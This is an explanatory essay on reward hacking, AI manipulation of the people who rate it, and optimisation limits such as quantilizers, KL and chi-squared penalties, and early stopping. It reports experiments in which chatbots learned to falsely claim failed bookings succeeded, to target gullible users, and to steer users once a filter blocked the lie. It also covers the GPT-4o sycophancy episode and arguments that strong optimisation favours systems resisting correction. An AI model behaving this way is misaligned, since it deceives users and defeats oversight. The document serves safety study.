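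A short horizon can also create the problem. Clickbait gets a click now but makes readers trust the recommendations less afterwards, so a system that looks only one step ahead chooses clickbait. A system with a longer horizon takes the lost trust into account, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a long horizon protects people only from influence that they come to resent, because only resentment eventually lowers the score. If the influence also makes people content with its results, a longer horizon makes that influence more attractive to the system.

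ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight objectives that still permit some influence. UD stands for "unambiguous desirability", which means that a policy must score at least as high as inaction by every set of standards the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, the agent picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other is better by some standards and at least as good by all the rest. If inaction scores 3 by the vault owner's present standards, the drug and the music lessons both fail, because they score 0 and 2.

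The rule also gives a veto to people who may never exist. If the AI could turn the owner into an addict, the addict's standards count, even if the AI never does so. If she might come across the drug by herself, and ordinary help would keep her away from it, the addict would score that help lower than doing nothing, so the AI could not give it. In Bob's case, the rule allows only inaction. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule may be too restrictive to be practical, and add that if nothing an AI could do is unambiguously good, its designers might ask whether to build it at all.

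### Manipulation and education

The numbers in Bob's story would also fit one in which he holds a comfortable prejudice and the AI can show him evidence against it. He hates the first lesson, comes to value the later ones, and slips back into his prejudice if they stop. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story in this way can make the same influence seem desirable without altering the mathematics. So we can't tell manipulation from education by the pattern of ratings before and after.

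Approval afterwards is a poor test, because the drug passes it. Consent beforehand is a better one, but people change their minds for good reasons as well as bad ones. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Some time later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant sticks to her first request, it could be protecting her from a lapse or overruling a decision she is entitled to make, and it can't tell which from the two requests alone.

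The means of persuasion seem to matter more. A teacher gives reasons that a pupil can check, which works much better for true conclusions than for false ones, whereas a drug works equally well for either. This distinguishes the clearest cases but not the harder ones, because an agent can select true statements for their effect, as with the truthful description of the plan to seal the diamond in concrete. A second test might be whether the agent would have said the same thing if it had made the person harder to please. A good teacher would, since good teaching often makes pupils more critical of their teachers, but an agent that chooses everything it says to raise its rating would not, even when what it says is true and useful.

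Anca Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, adds in the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024) that a little persuasion is fine when an AI teaches or assists someone. But a reward model trained only on small amounts of persuasion may reward any amount, as with the plan that had ten thousand safety checks. In one of her hypothetical examples, an assistant cannot book a table because the restaurant is full. Without telling the user this, it persuades him that he wants to eat somewhere else, books a table there and gets a thumbs-up. A friend might recommend the same place, but would mention that the first one was full.

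It would help if Carroll and colleagues' model could represent whether and how people want their own standards to change. Its reward functions score states and actions, but they can't directly score the change from one reward function to another. Bob can therefore object to seeing the material, but not to the conversion itself. Carroll and colleagues suggest that letting people evaluate such changes might better capture personal autonomy and which influence is legitimate.

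Ratings also mix what people want with what they believe. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them because she thinks they are healthier. If she is wrong about the health benefits, telling her so will change her choice but not what she ultimately cares about. Correcting her belief seems the least objectionable kind of influence, but an agent that has recorded only that she rates vegetables highly cannot distinguish it from an attempt to change her tastes. If the agent keeps to her current ratings, it also preserves the false belief behind them.

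### Is there anything for the ratings to miss?

People may not have true values for an agent to lead them away from, although talk of manipulation seems to assume that they do. A person's preferences depend on her mood, on how someone phrases the question, and on the order in which she read certain books. Any account of what she "really" wants relies on a simplified model of her as a planner with goals, and several such models may fit her behaviour equally well but attribute different goals to her. MIRI compares a very capable AI to an adult who tries to help a toddler achieve its aims. The adult may notice that the toddler seems to want almost anything if asked the right questions.

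The objection counts against the simple picture in which a rating is a true value plus an error, but things can still go wrong without that picture. People who disagree about what makes a good life can agree that the drug would ruin one, even without a complete list of anyone's values. People also have opinions about how others should influence them and how to settle conflicts between their own wishes. Those opinions may be vague and inconsistent too, but they give people enough grounds to condemn many ways of raising a rating.

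If anything, the objection makes the problem worse. If the owner's values depend partly on the order in which she meets new ideas, an agent that controls this order can lead her to any of several sets of values, each of which she will sincerely endorse. The agent will choose the set that is easiest to satisfy, and there may be no fact about her that proves it chose wrongly. If she had fixed true values, someone might at least discover that her judgements no longer matched them.

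Carroll and colleagues reach a similar position using a formal model. They assume that the designers know all of a person's possible reward functions and exactly how she moves between them, and still find no objective without serious flaws. More data about people would therefore not be enough to solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people usually manage to help each other in acceptable ways, even without a general theory of how to help someone whose wishes change.

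### Training on simulated users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on users' approval produces manipulation in practice. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then ran another round with the updated model.

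They used four kinds of conversation. In the first set of experiments, every simulated user rewarded the wrong behaviour:

- Users of a therapy chatbot wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or commit violence, and liked to hear that they should. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- Users asked an assistant to book something, and the booking tool failed where they could not see it. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to talk them out of the trip.
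- Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they did try it, they enjoyed it and gave better ratings for the rest of the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more of them went ahead.
- Users asked political questions that revealed their opinions. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapy and politics chatbots were mostly sycophantic, meaning that they went along with what users already wanted in order to please them. The other two cases come closer to changing the person who judges. The smoking advice changed what people did and therefore how they felt when they gave their next rating, and the booking assistant behaved much like the one in Dragan's restaurant example.

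Not all real users are so easy to exploit, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only a small share of susceptible users, whose background information implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these people made up only 2 per cent of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

A small minority of susceptible users is enough to reward harmful encouragement. Suppose 2 per cent of users are susceptible, and that good advice earns 1 from ordinary users and 0 from susceptible ones, while harmful encouragement earns the reverse. A model that gives everyone good advice averages 0.98, one that encourages everyone averages 0.02, and one that can tell the two groups apart averages 1. The other 98 per cent of users never receive the harmful encouragement, so their feedback does not discourage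 it. The behaviour is also hard to notice, because someone who reads 50 conversations at random has more than a one in three chance of seeing none with a susceptible user.

The researchers included the users' character traits in the model's input, which makes the groups easier to tell apart than in real life. In a further test, the model still learned to target susceptible users when the text did not describe them as gullible. Paid evaluators may be less vulnerable to this targeting, because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge it and can only exploit weaknesses that most people share.

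### Safeguards that moved the problem

One of the two kinds of safeguard that Williams and colleagues tried was to mix ordinary safety training into every round. Even when safety examples made up three quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the therapy chatbot's harmful behaviour. They did improve its results on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, so a developer who relied on such tests would have concluded that the safeguard worked.

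The tests were already poor at detecting the problem, because a general test contains few of the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour. Training on exploitable feedback often did not change the scores, and when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the scores no longer differed from the original model's.

The other safeguard was a second language model that removed harmful conversations before they could serve as training examples. This worked better, but no version of it was clearly the best. In the booking task, the filter stopped the assistant from learning to falsely claim that bookings had succeeded. The assistant then learned to steer users away from booking, which was harder for the filter to detect. Users may never notice this subtler influence on what they want, whereas they would soon have discovered that they had no ticket.

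Williams and colleagues also had a trained therapy model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model almost always justified its harmful advice as being for the user's own good, sometimes by misreading the facts of the case, though training had never rewarded written reasoning. Such reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its answer, so it is weak evidence that the model intends to manipulate. The result is also a reason not to judge a plan by the justification given for it.

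The obvious weakness of these experiments is that no real person took part. Williams and colleagues concede that the smoking scenario is unrealistic, but defend the others by arguing that a few exploitable users would be enough to produce the harmful behaviour. They found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the result does not depend on one small model. The conversations lasted only one or two steps. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and the harm did not noticeably increase. The experiments therefore do not show whether an agent would learn to change someone gradually over months.

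### The GPT-4o update

A much larger case began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. By 27 April the company had decided something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

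The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, the model's memory of past conversations, and newer data. One of them added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

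OpenAI's automated tests of the new model generally gave good results, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI did not test for it when deciding whether a model was ready for release. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease.

So users' approval influenced the outcome twice, as a reward in training and as a reason to release the model. The trial was unlikely to catch the problem, because the model had just flattered the people who were asked whether they liked it. OpenAI's accounts don't establish that the model changed anyone's standards, let alone that it aimed to. But they show that OpenAI took users' enjoyment of sycophancy as evidence of quality, even though it knew about sycophancy and had discussed the risk for this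 model.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That change should help where people eventually tire of flattery or regret the decisions it encouraged. But Carroll and colleagues' argument about horizons implies that it would not protect people who come to depend on flattery and remain satisfied.

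Other changes rely less on user satisfaction. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releasing a model, treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when user trials look good, give more weight to its testers' impressions, and let volunteers try some models early. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it then trained its next generation of models to be less sycophantic by scoring their answers for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real ones and using the score as a reward. On a fixed set of test messages, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the faster GPT-5 model 0.052 and the slower reasoning model 0.040. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers from the faster model were 69 per cent less common for free users and 75 per cent less common for paying users.

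These are the company's own measurements, and the figures from real use were preliminary. A sycophancy score is also another proxy, so training against it may remove the flattery that the scorer recognises and leave subtler kinds, as the filter did in the booking experiment. Unlike the thumbs-up signal, though, the score adds a judgement that doesn't come from the person being flattered.

### How well AI systems persuade

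To gain from changing its judge, an agent must be able to change her. The best recent measurement of this ability is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

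| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, compared with the control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the proposals, spent about eight hours on paid research and stood to win up to £1,000. Their coaching, in a second experiment, let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Across these two experiments, the researchers assessed 275 people individually, and none had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among participants who opposed a proposal at the start, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI,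 compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the groups of human persuaders. The influence also extended beyond answers on a scale. In the last experiment, AI systems were more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to charity.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. In the first experiment its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This makes manipulation harder to distinguish from education, because a good teacher also supplies many relevant facts. Whether the AI is educating people depends on whether its facts are true and what it leaves out.

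Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger that AI systems with the wrong goals might persuade the people who audit them. In their experiments, however, the researchers instructed the AI to persuade, and participants rated a policy, not the AI. The results therefore do not show that an agent seeks high ratings, or that it would decide by itself to change its judge to get them. Participants also gave their ratings right after one conversation, so the shifts in opinion are weak evidence about whether an agent could permanently change someone's standards. Limiting the length and speed of an agent's messages would make it less persuasive, but would also restrict what it can tell a judge who needs to understand a complicated plan.

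## Limits on how hard the rating is optimised

In the example with one faulty plan in a million, the agent did better with a moderate search than with an enormous one. This suggests keeping the owner's imperfect ratings but limiting how hard the agent tries to raise them. The designer then has to choose a limit without knowing which plans the owner misjudges.

### Settling for an acceptable plan

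An agent satisfices if it accepts any option that is good enough, rather than looking for the best one. Suppose a judge marks as acceptable every future she would call really great, and an AI picks one of these at random. An AI that maximised the rating would choose a siren world, which looks irresistible but hides something terrible. When the choice is random, a siren world's extra appeal doesn't make it more likely to be picked than any other acceptable future.

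If the AI picks an acceptable future at random, the risk of picking a siren world is the proportion of acceptable futures that are siren worlds. If one future in a thousand is acceptable and honest, and one in a billion is a siren world, that risk is about one in a million. The AI could also go through the futures in random order and take the first acceptable one. This is still a random choice among acceptable futures, so the risk is the same, but the judge has to inspect only about 1,000 futures on average.

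The result depends heavily on the threshold, and a judge who raises it for safety makes a disaster more likely. In the earlier example of a billion good worlds and a thousand siren worlds rated 99, a random choice among the worlds rated above 80 is almost always safe. With a threshold of 90, the AI picks a siren world about once in 430 times. Only about 290 good worlds are rated above 95, so with that threshold the AI picks a siren world 78 per cent of the time.

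Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They assume that the judge's errors are heavy-tailed and independent of true value, and that true values have a sufficiently lighter tail. Raising the threshold then eventually brings the average true value of acceptable plans back towards that of a random plan, much as in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results.

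A modest goal also doesn't guarantee modest methods. An agent that only has to keep the diamond in the vault until tomorrow could still lock everyone out of the building to make sure. Or it could build a second agent that maximises the rating, since a maximiser is very likely to reach any achievable threshold.

### Searching only a few options

Another limit is to have the AI search a small number of options and take the highest-rated. A small search will probably miss the siren worlds, but it may miss the good ones too. If only one future in a trillion is good, the AI has to search about three trillion to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a good one. If siren worlds are a thousand times rarer than good ones, a search of that size has about a 0.3 per cent chance of including a siren world. So the search is safe only if siren worlds are much rarer than good ones, and the same is true of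 random choice among acceptable futures.

Designers could improve the odds by searching only futures that they have some reason to think might be good. Suppose humanity faces 25 important yes-or-no decisions, such as which charities to support or which of 25 very different AI systems to switch on. There are 2^25 combinations of answers, or about 33.6 million. Because the decisions matter, these futures are more likely to include a good one than the same number of random futures.

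Whether this search is safe depends on how rare misleading futures are. If one in a million is misleading, the set contains about 34 on average, and the highest-rated future is probably one of them. If one in a billion is misleading, the chance that the set contains any is about 3 per cent. That chance falls below 1 per cent only if misleading futures are rarer than about one in 3.3 billion. Nobody knows the real figure, and it may differ between random futures and those that people build out of important decisions.

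The calculation also treats the futures as separate draws, but each of the 25 AI systems is switched on in half of them, or almost 17 million combinations. If one of those systems itself optimises for the judge's approval, it would do its own search inside each of those futures, and limiting the number of combinations would achieve very little. The proposal therefore requires that none of the options optimises for approval. To check this, the designers would have to know what each system is really aiming at, which is a large part of the original problem.

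### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a limit that comes with a proof. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that her quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of plans that are usually safe to carry out. These might be the plans that human security guards would propose, weighted by how often they would propose each one. The quantilizer ranks the plans by rating and picks one at random from the top fraction f. If f is 100 per cent, it imitates the guards. As f shrinks towards zero, it comes closer to always taking the highest-rated plan any guard might propose.

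Let P(a) be the probability of plan a under the trusted distribution, and e(a) the amount by which the owner overrates it, with zero for plans she rates correctly or too low. Suppose the average overestimate, the sum of P(a) × e(a) over all plans, is at most c. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction and scales up the remaining probabilities until they add up to one, so it picks plan a with a probability of at most P(a)/f. Its average overestimate is therefore

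sum over all a of [P(a)/f] × e(a) ≤ c/f.

In the worst case, all the overrated plans are in the top fraction. A designer who can tolerate an average overestimate of r can set f to c/r, without knowing which plans the owner overrates. On a scale from 0 to 10 with c = 0.01, the owner overrates a plan chosen from the top 1 per cent by at most 1 point on average. With the top 0.1 per cent, the limit is 10 points, which is the full range of the scale and so gives no protection.

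By the same reasoning, if misleading plans occur once in a million, a quantilizer with f = 1 per cent picks one at most once in 10,000 times, however highly the owner rates such plans. The table shows the results for the earlier example with one faulty plan in a million.

| Top fraction | Chance of picking a faulty plan | Average true value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1.9 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 2.4 |
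| 0.01% | 1 in 100 | 2.8 |
| 0.001% | 1 in 10 | 2.9 |
| 0.0001% | Certain | 0.0 |

As MIRI warns, a designer who keeps reducing f sees better results at almost every step until the agent fails completely. The agent fails sooner if the faulty plans are harmful. For example, if each is worth −1,000, the average true value is still about 1.8 when the agent chooses from the top 1 per cent of plans, but about −7 when it chooses from the top 0.01 per cent.

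The limit also applies to excellent plans. If a guard would think of an excellent plan one time in a billion, a quantilizer with f = 1 per cent picks it at most one time in ten million. The quantilizer can do somewhat better than the people it imitates, but is very unlikely to do anything they would almost never do.

A simpler method is best-of-n sampling from the trusted distribution. The agent can pick a plan only if it was among the n draws, so the probability that it picks plan a is at most n × P(a). With n = 100, the chance of picking a one-in-a-million plan is again at most 1 in 10,000. In the example, the best of 100 plans has an average true value of 1.8, slightly below the quantilizer's 1.9. A comment on *explained simply quantilizers* also calls the method almost as good. The quantilizer does slightly better because no other strategy with the same limit on how much it can multiply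 any plan's probability gets a higher expected rating, as *when to use quantilization* explains.

### When the guarantee fails

The proof needs a limit on the average overestimate. Knowing that overestimates and underestimates balance out is not enough. Suppose one in a million of the guards' plans would burn down the city, another one in a million would do an equal amount of good, and the ratings reflect neither effect. The average error is zero, but a quantilizer could make the first plan 100 times more likely and never pick the second.

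Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out which strategy has the best guarantee in different cases. A designer who knows only the average of what the rating leaves out should use a quantilizer if the omitted effects can be arbitrarily bad but their benefit is limited. If they can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee. If the harm any plan can do is limited, either imitation or plain maximisation has a better guarantee than a quantilizer.

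Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks in which the agent's reward differed from what the designer wanted. In Mountain Car, the agent had to drive out of a valley but was rewarded for being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards but was rewarded for leaning forwards. In a pinball game, the agent earned the normal score, but the designer did not want it to trap the ball between two bumpers, where it could score indefinitely. Each quantilizer learned to imitate the best-scoring fraction of human demonstrations.

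Agents that maximised the reward exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers outperformed them. In Hopper, a quantilizer that used the top 1 per cent of demonstrations also did substantially better than plain imitation of all of them, but larger fractions made little difference. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. One of these was pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The quantilizers may have done worse there because Carey had only 380 games to learn from, and the top 1 per cent of those is about four games.

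### Where the trusted distribution comes from

MIRI asks how a designer would find a trusted distribution and estimate its average error, c. An obvious candidate is what people would do, which can be approximated by a language model that has only learned to imitate human writing. But rare disasters can make up most of c, and ordinary testing would probably miss them. Suppose one human plan in a million does 100,000 points of damage that isn't reflected in its rating. These plans add 0.1 to c, and up to 10 points to the average overestimate of a quantilizer with f = 1 per cent.

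Human plans also include those of swindlers and salespeople, which are more likely than most to mislead a judge. And if the designers have already trained the model to win approval, its typical outputs are no longer typical human plans. Best-of-n sampling from such a model still limits how much further the final selection can optimise for approval, but it doesn't protect against what the model learned earlier. It also isn't clear how to train a quantilizer. One participant in a discussion on the newsletter of the research group Forethought called this an open problem.

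### Repeated choices and new agents

A small risk adds up if the agent takes it every day. If each daily choice has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a misleading plan, the chance that the agent picks at least one in a year is about 3.6 per cent.

A quantilizer gives less protection when its separate choices combine into one plan. Suppose a fraud takes ten steps, and a guard would take the required action at each step one time in ten. Guards would then complete the fraud by accident once in ten billion times. If the required action has the highest rating at every step, a quantilizer that chooses from the top 10 per cent each time will always complete the fraud. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

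The designers could have the agent rank whole sequences of actions instead. With f = 10 per cent, the chance of the fraud would then be at most one in a billion. But the agent would make only one top-10-per-cent selection for all ten steps, so it might do little better than the guards.

A quantilizer has no special reason to build agents that quantilize, or to keep quantilizing when it improves its own program. An agent that maximises its own goal, by contrast, usually has a reason to give that goal to any agent it builds. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer would avoid handing its decisions to a maximiser if doing so would be bizarre under the trusted distribution.

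This protection depends on how people behave, and programmers quite often build systems that maximise a score. If one plan in a thousand under the trusted distribution builds such a system, and these plans get high ratings, a quantilizer with f = 1 per cent may choose one of them up to 10 per cent of the time. The quantilizer's limit on optimisation would not constrain the system it built.

### KL penalties

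In RLHF with a KL penalty, the designers maximise

expected reward − β × KL divergence,

where β sets the price of moving away from the original model. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(reward/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one.

A quantilizer never makes an answer more than 1/f times as likely, but this formula has no such cap. Suppose ordinary answers earn a reward of 0 and a faulty answer that occurs one time in a million before training earns 20. The trained model gives the faulty answer about 2 per cent of the time with β = 2 and 99.8 per cent of the time with β = 1. The safe value of β therefore depends on how large the errors in the reward can be.

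Kwa and colleagues prove that if rewards have a heavy tail, there are models with an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Such a model behaves normally almost all the time but very occasionally gives an answer with an enormous reward.

For example, suppose the chance that an answer's reward exceeds t is 1/t³. One answer in a billion then has a reward above 1,000. A model that gives such answers 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average reward by more than 10 points at a KL divergence of only about 0.15. Giving answers with rewards above a million once in 100,000 times would raise the average by a similar amount, at a divergence of about 0.0003. With a lighter tail, where the chance of exceeding t is e^−t, the same two changes would each produce a divergence of about 10.

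If the enormous rewards come from errors, the true value of the model's answers hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the model is still about as good as it was before training. They also prove that true value rises without limit as the designers relax the penalty, provided that the errors have a light tail and are independent of true value, and that true value has no upper limit.

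The theorem shows that these bad solutions exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary penalty, both the reward and the divergence will more likely keep growing, which may still improve true value. They worry more about designers holding the divergence at a fixed level. A model can then increase its reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, and offset the added divergence by exploiting less often or giving worse ordinary answers. Once the exploits supply most of the reward, worse ordinary answers reduce it less.

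Limiting the reward to a fixed range rules out this failure but can introduce another. If a share-trading agent's reward stops changing beyond a certain profit or loss, the agent has no reason to avoid a much larger loss.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, have heavy tails. They used each model to score 30,000 random strings of text, and the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The rewards mostly followed roughly a bell curve, though the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also used an automated search to find inputs with unusually high rewards. A chatbot that used the highest-scoring input 1 per cent of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of reward, at a divergence of 13.35. The same divergence would be enough to restrict the chatbot to its top one in about 630,000 answers.

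So these two models show little sign of the heavy tails that make a KL penalty useless, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible inputs. But light-tailed errors that are independent of true value cannot explain why true reward eventually fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on true value. In their example, the judge assesses exceptional plans perfectly and makes errors only about ordinary ones. Her errors have light tails and average zero at every level of true value, yet the highest ratings go almost entirely to ordinary plans that she overrated. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

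### Penalising where the actions lead

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a different penalty. They start from a base policy, such as the way people normally drive, and assume that reward and true value are correlated in the situations it leads to. They say an agent is reward hacking if it optimises the reward and ends up with a lower true value than the base policy. Their main theorem states that

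true gain ≥ (1/r) × [reward gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations, and r is the correlation. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the agent has moved from the base policy. It equals the average ratio of the agent's probability of an action to the base policy's, weighted by how often the agent takes each action, minus one.

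For a quantilizer, χ² is 1/f − 1, so the theorem shows how small f can safely be. If the correlation is 0.9 and ratings follow a bell curve, choosing from the top 10 per cent guarantees a true gain of at least half a standard deviation, but choosing from the top 1 per cent does not guarantee any gain. With a correlation of 0.99, choosing from the top 1 per cent guarantees a gain of about 1.3 standard deviations.

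Chi-squared divergence grows much faster than KL divergence when an agent starts doing something that used to be extremely rare. In the heavy-tailed example, raising the probability of a type of answer from one in a billion to 1 per cent gave a KL divergence of 0.15 but a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000. Moving to even rarer answers with larger rewards reduced the KL divergence, but it would increase the chi-squared divergence further.

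The other change, made by Laidlaw and colleagues, is for the penalty to compare how often the agent and the original model reach a given situation and act in a given way there. The usual KL penalty in RLHF compares their choices at each step. In Laidlaw and colleagues' simulation of diabetes treatment, an agent rewarded for saving money gave slightly less insulin each time. Each decision was close to normal, but the patient's blood sugar moved far outside the healthy range. Penalising the change in situations discourages this, and it also addresses the way a quantilizer's small steps can add up to a fraud.

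Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five environments. Higher values are better, and the figures for traffic and diabetes are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Usual KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
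| Diabetes treatment | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, every agent did much worse than the base policy. In the traffic simulation, for example, self-driving cars raised the average speed by blocking the slip roads, so motorway traffic flowed freely while everyone else waited. The usual KL penalty prevented the worst results, but agents trained with it did practically no better than the base policy in the pandemic and diabetes simulations.

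In RLHF, where the whole answer counts as a single action, the two ways of comparing policies are equivalent. The chi-squared penalty's advantage there was small compared with the variation between training runs, and the experiment used a larger reward model in place of human judgement. Each figure also comes from the penalty strength that gave the highest true value. A designer who cannot measure true value would have to choose the strength some other way. The theorem suggests a strength, but it depends on the correlation, which the designer would also have to estimate.

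### Pessimistic estimates

Laidlaw and colleagues' bound is pessimistic because it assumes the worst true value that fits the known correlation. A designer can also be pessimistic about the reward model itself. One common method is to train several reward models and use their lowest score, or to subtract an amount that grows with their disagreement.

Suppose five models score a plan with a fake diamond 10, 10, 9, 10 and 3, and an honest plan 7, 8, 7, 7 and 8. The fake has the higher average, 8.4 to 7.4, but the honest plan has the higher minimum, 7 to 3. Using the minimum works here because one model detected something the others missed.

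If all five models learned from the comparisons of an owner who cannot tell a fake diamond from a real one, they will probably all give the fake a high score. Pessimism about disagreement does not protect against a mistake the models share. Even when it works, it makes the agent pass over good new ideas along with bad ones, because the models are likely to disagree about any unfamiliar plan.

### Stopping early

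A designer can also let the agent optimise the plain rating and stop while true value is still rising. Gao and colleagues' curves for language models suggest that stopping too early does less harm than stopping too late. Their formulas measure distance from the starting point as the square root of the KL divergence. In their best-of-n formula, a designer who goes half the distance to the peak in true value achieves 75 per cent of the maximum gain. One who goes three times the distance to the peak ends up below the starting point by three times the maximum gain. In their reinforcement learning formula, going half the distance achieves about 85 per cent of the maximum gain.

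To stop halfway to the peak, though, the designer has to know roughly where it is. The usual method is to pause training regularly, have a better judge assess some outputs, and stop when the assessments get worse. This can work for mistakes the better judge recognises. Aouad and colleagues could find the best point for each proxy afterwards because the model that stood in for their judge could score every answer. A company that trains on human approval has no such judge for plans that would mislead everyone.

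How soon the decline begins also depends on errors the agent may not know about. Suppose an agent shops for a household, using imperfect estimates of how much the household values each product, and ranks 1,000 ways of spending the budget. In one simulation with moderate errors, the options the agent ranked highest were also the best on average. When the errors had three times the spread, true value rose with rank until about the top 50 options and then fell sharply, so the agent would have done better to choose the option at the 95th percentile than the one it ranked first.

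### The case for a principled limit

In *Take Goodhart Seriously* (October 2025), Maier, Maier and David argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and conclude that general-purpose AI systems need a principled limit on how far developers optimise them.

What a trained system does differs from what its developer wants for two reasons. First, the objective never captures everything the developer intends. Second, the trained model never meets that objective exactly, because it cannot represent every possible function, its data are limited, and training ends before finding the best solution.

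Maier and colleagues rely on theorems by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka, in which the effect of strong optimisation depends on whether the error has a heavier tail than the true goal. They argue that because nobody can write human goals down as a formula, nobody can know how heavy the error's tail is or calculate where optimisation starts to do harm. They consider harm a plausible default because the error can grow in any of the many respects that the objective leaves out.

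In systems that act independently, Maier and colleagues expect this harm to be a loss of control. Almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that keeps running, gains resources and prevents people from changing it, so strong optimisation would favour systems that resist correction. Developers could not undo such a failure, so they could not use trial and error to find out how much optimisation is safe. Maier and colleagues propose that developers stop training early enough to leave a safety margin, or limit a model's capacity so that it cannot improve beyond a certain point.

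The two gaps exist, but this proves little unless they have dangerous tails, and Maier and colleagues accept that the theorems cover only particular families of distributions. The light-tailed rewards that Kwa and colleagues measured are some evidence against the heavy-tailed case, though light tails did not prevent the decline that Gao and colleagues observed.

It may still be possible to find the breaking point without a formula. The vault's owner cannot define a good plan, but she can recognise many good and bad ones, and evaluators can use such judgements to measure when a system gets worse. Gao and colleagues, for instance, used their best-of-n curve to predict the results of much larger searches. The claim that nobody can locate the point in advance is therefore too strong for errors that a better judge can see, but much more convincing for rare errors that no test includes and for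 plans that mislead every available judge. In those cases, measured approval would keep rising as the system passed the breaking point.

The risk of irreversible failure strengthens the case for a limit, even if the tails are uncertain. Suppose another round of training would add 1 point of true value but has a one-in-1,000 chance of losing 10,000 points. The expected loss is 10 points, so the developer should not continue without good evidence that the chance is below one in 10,000, which ordinary tests could hardly provide.

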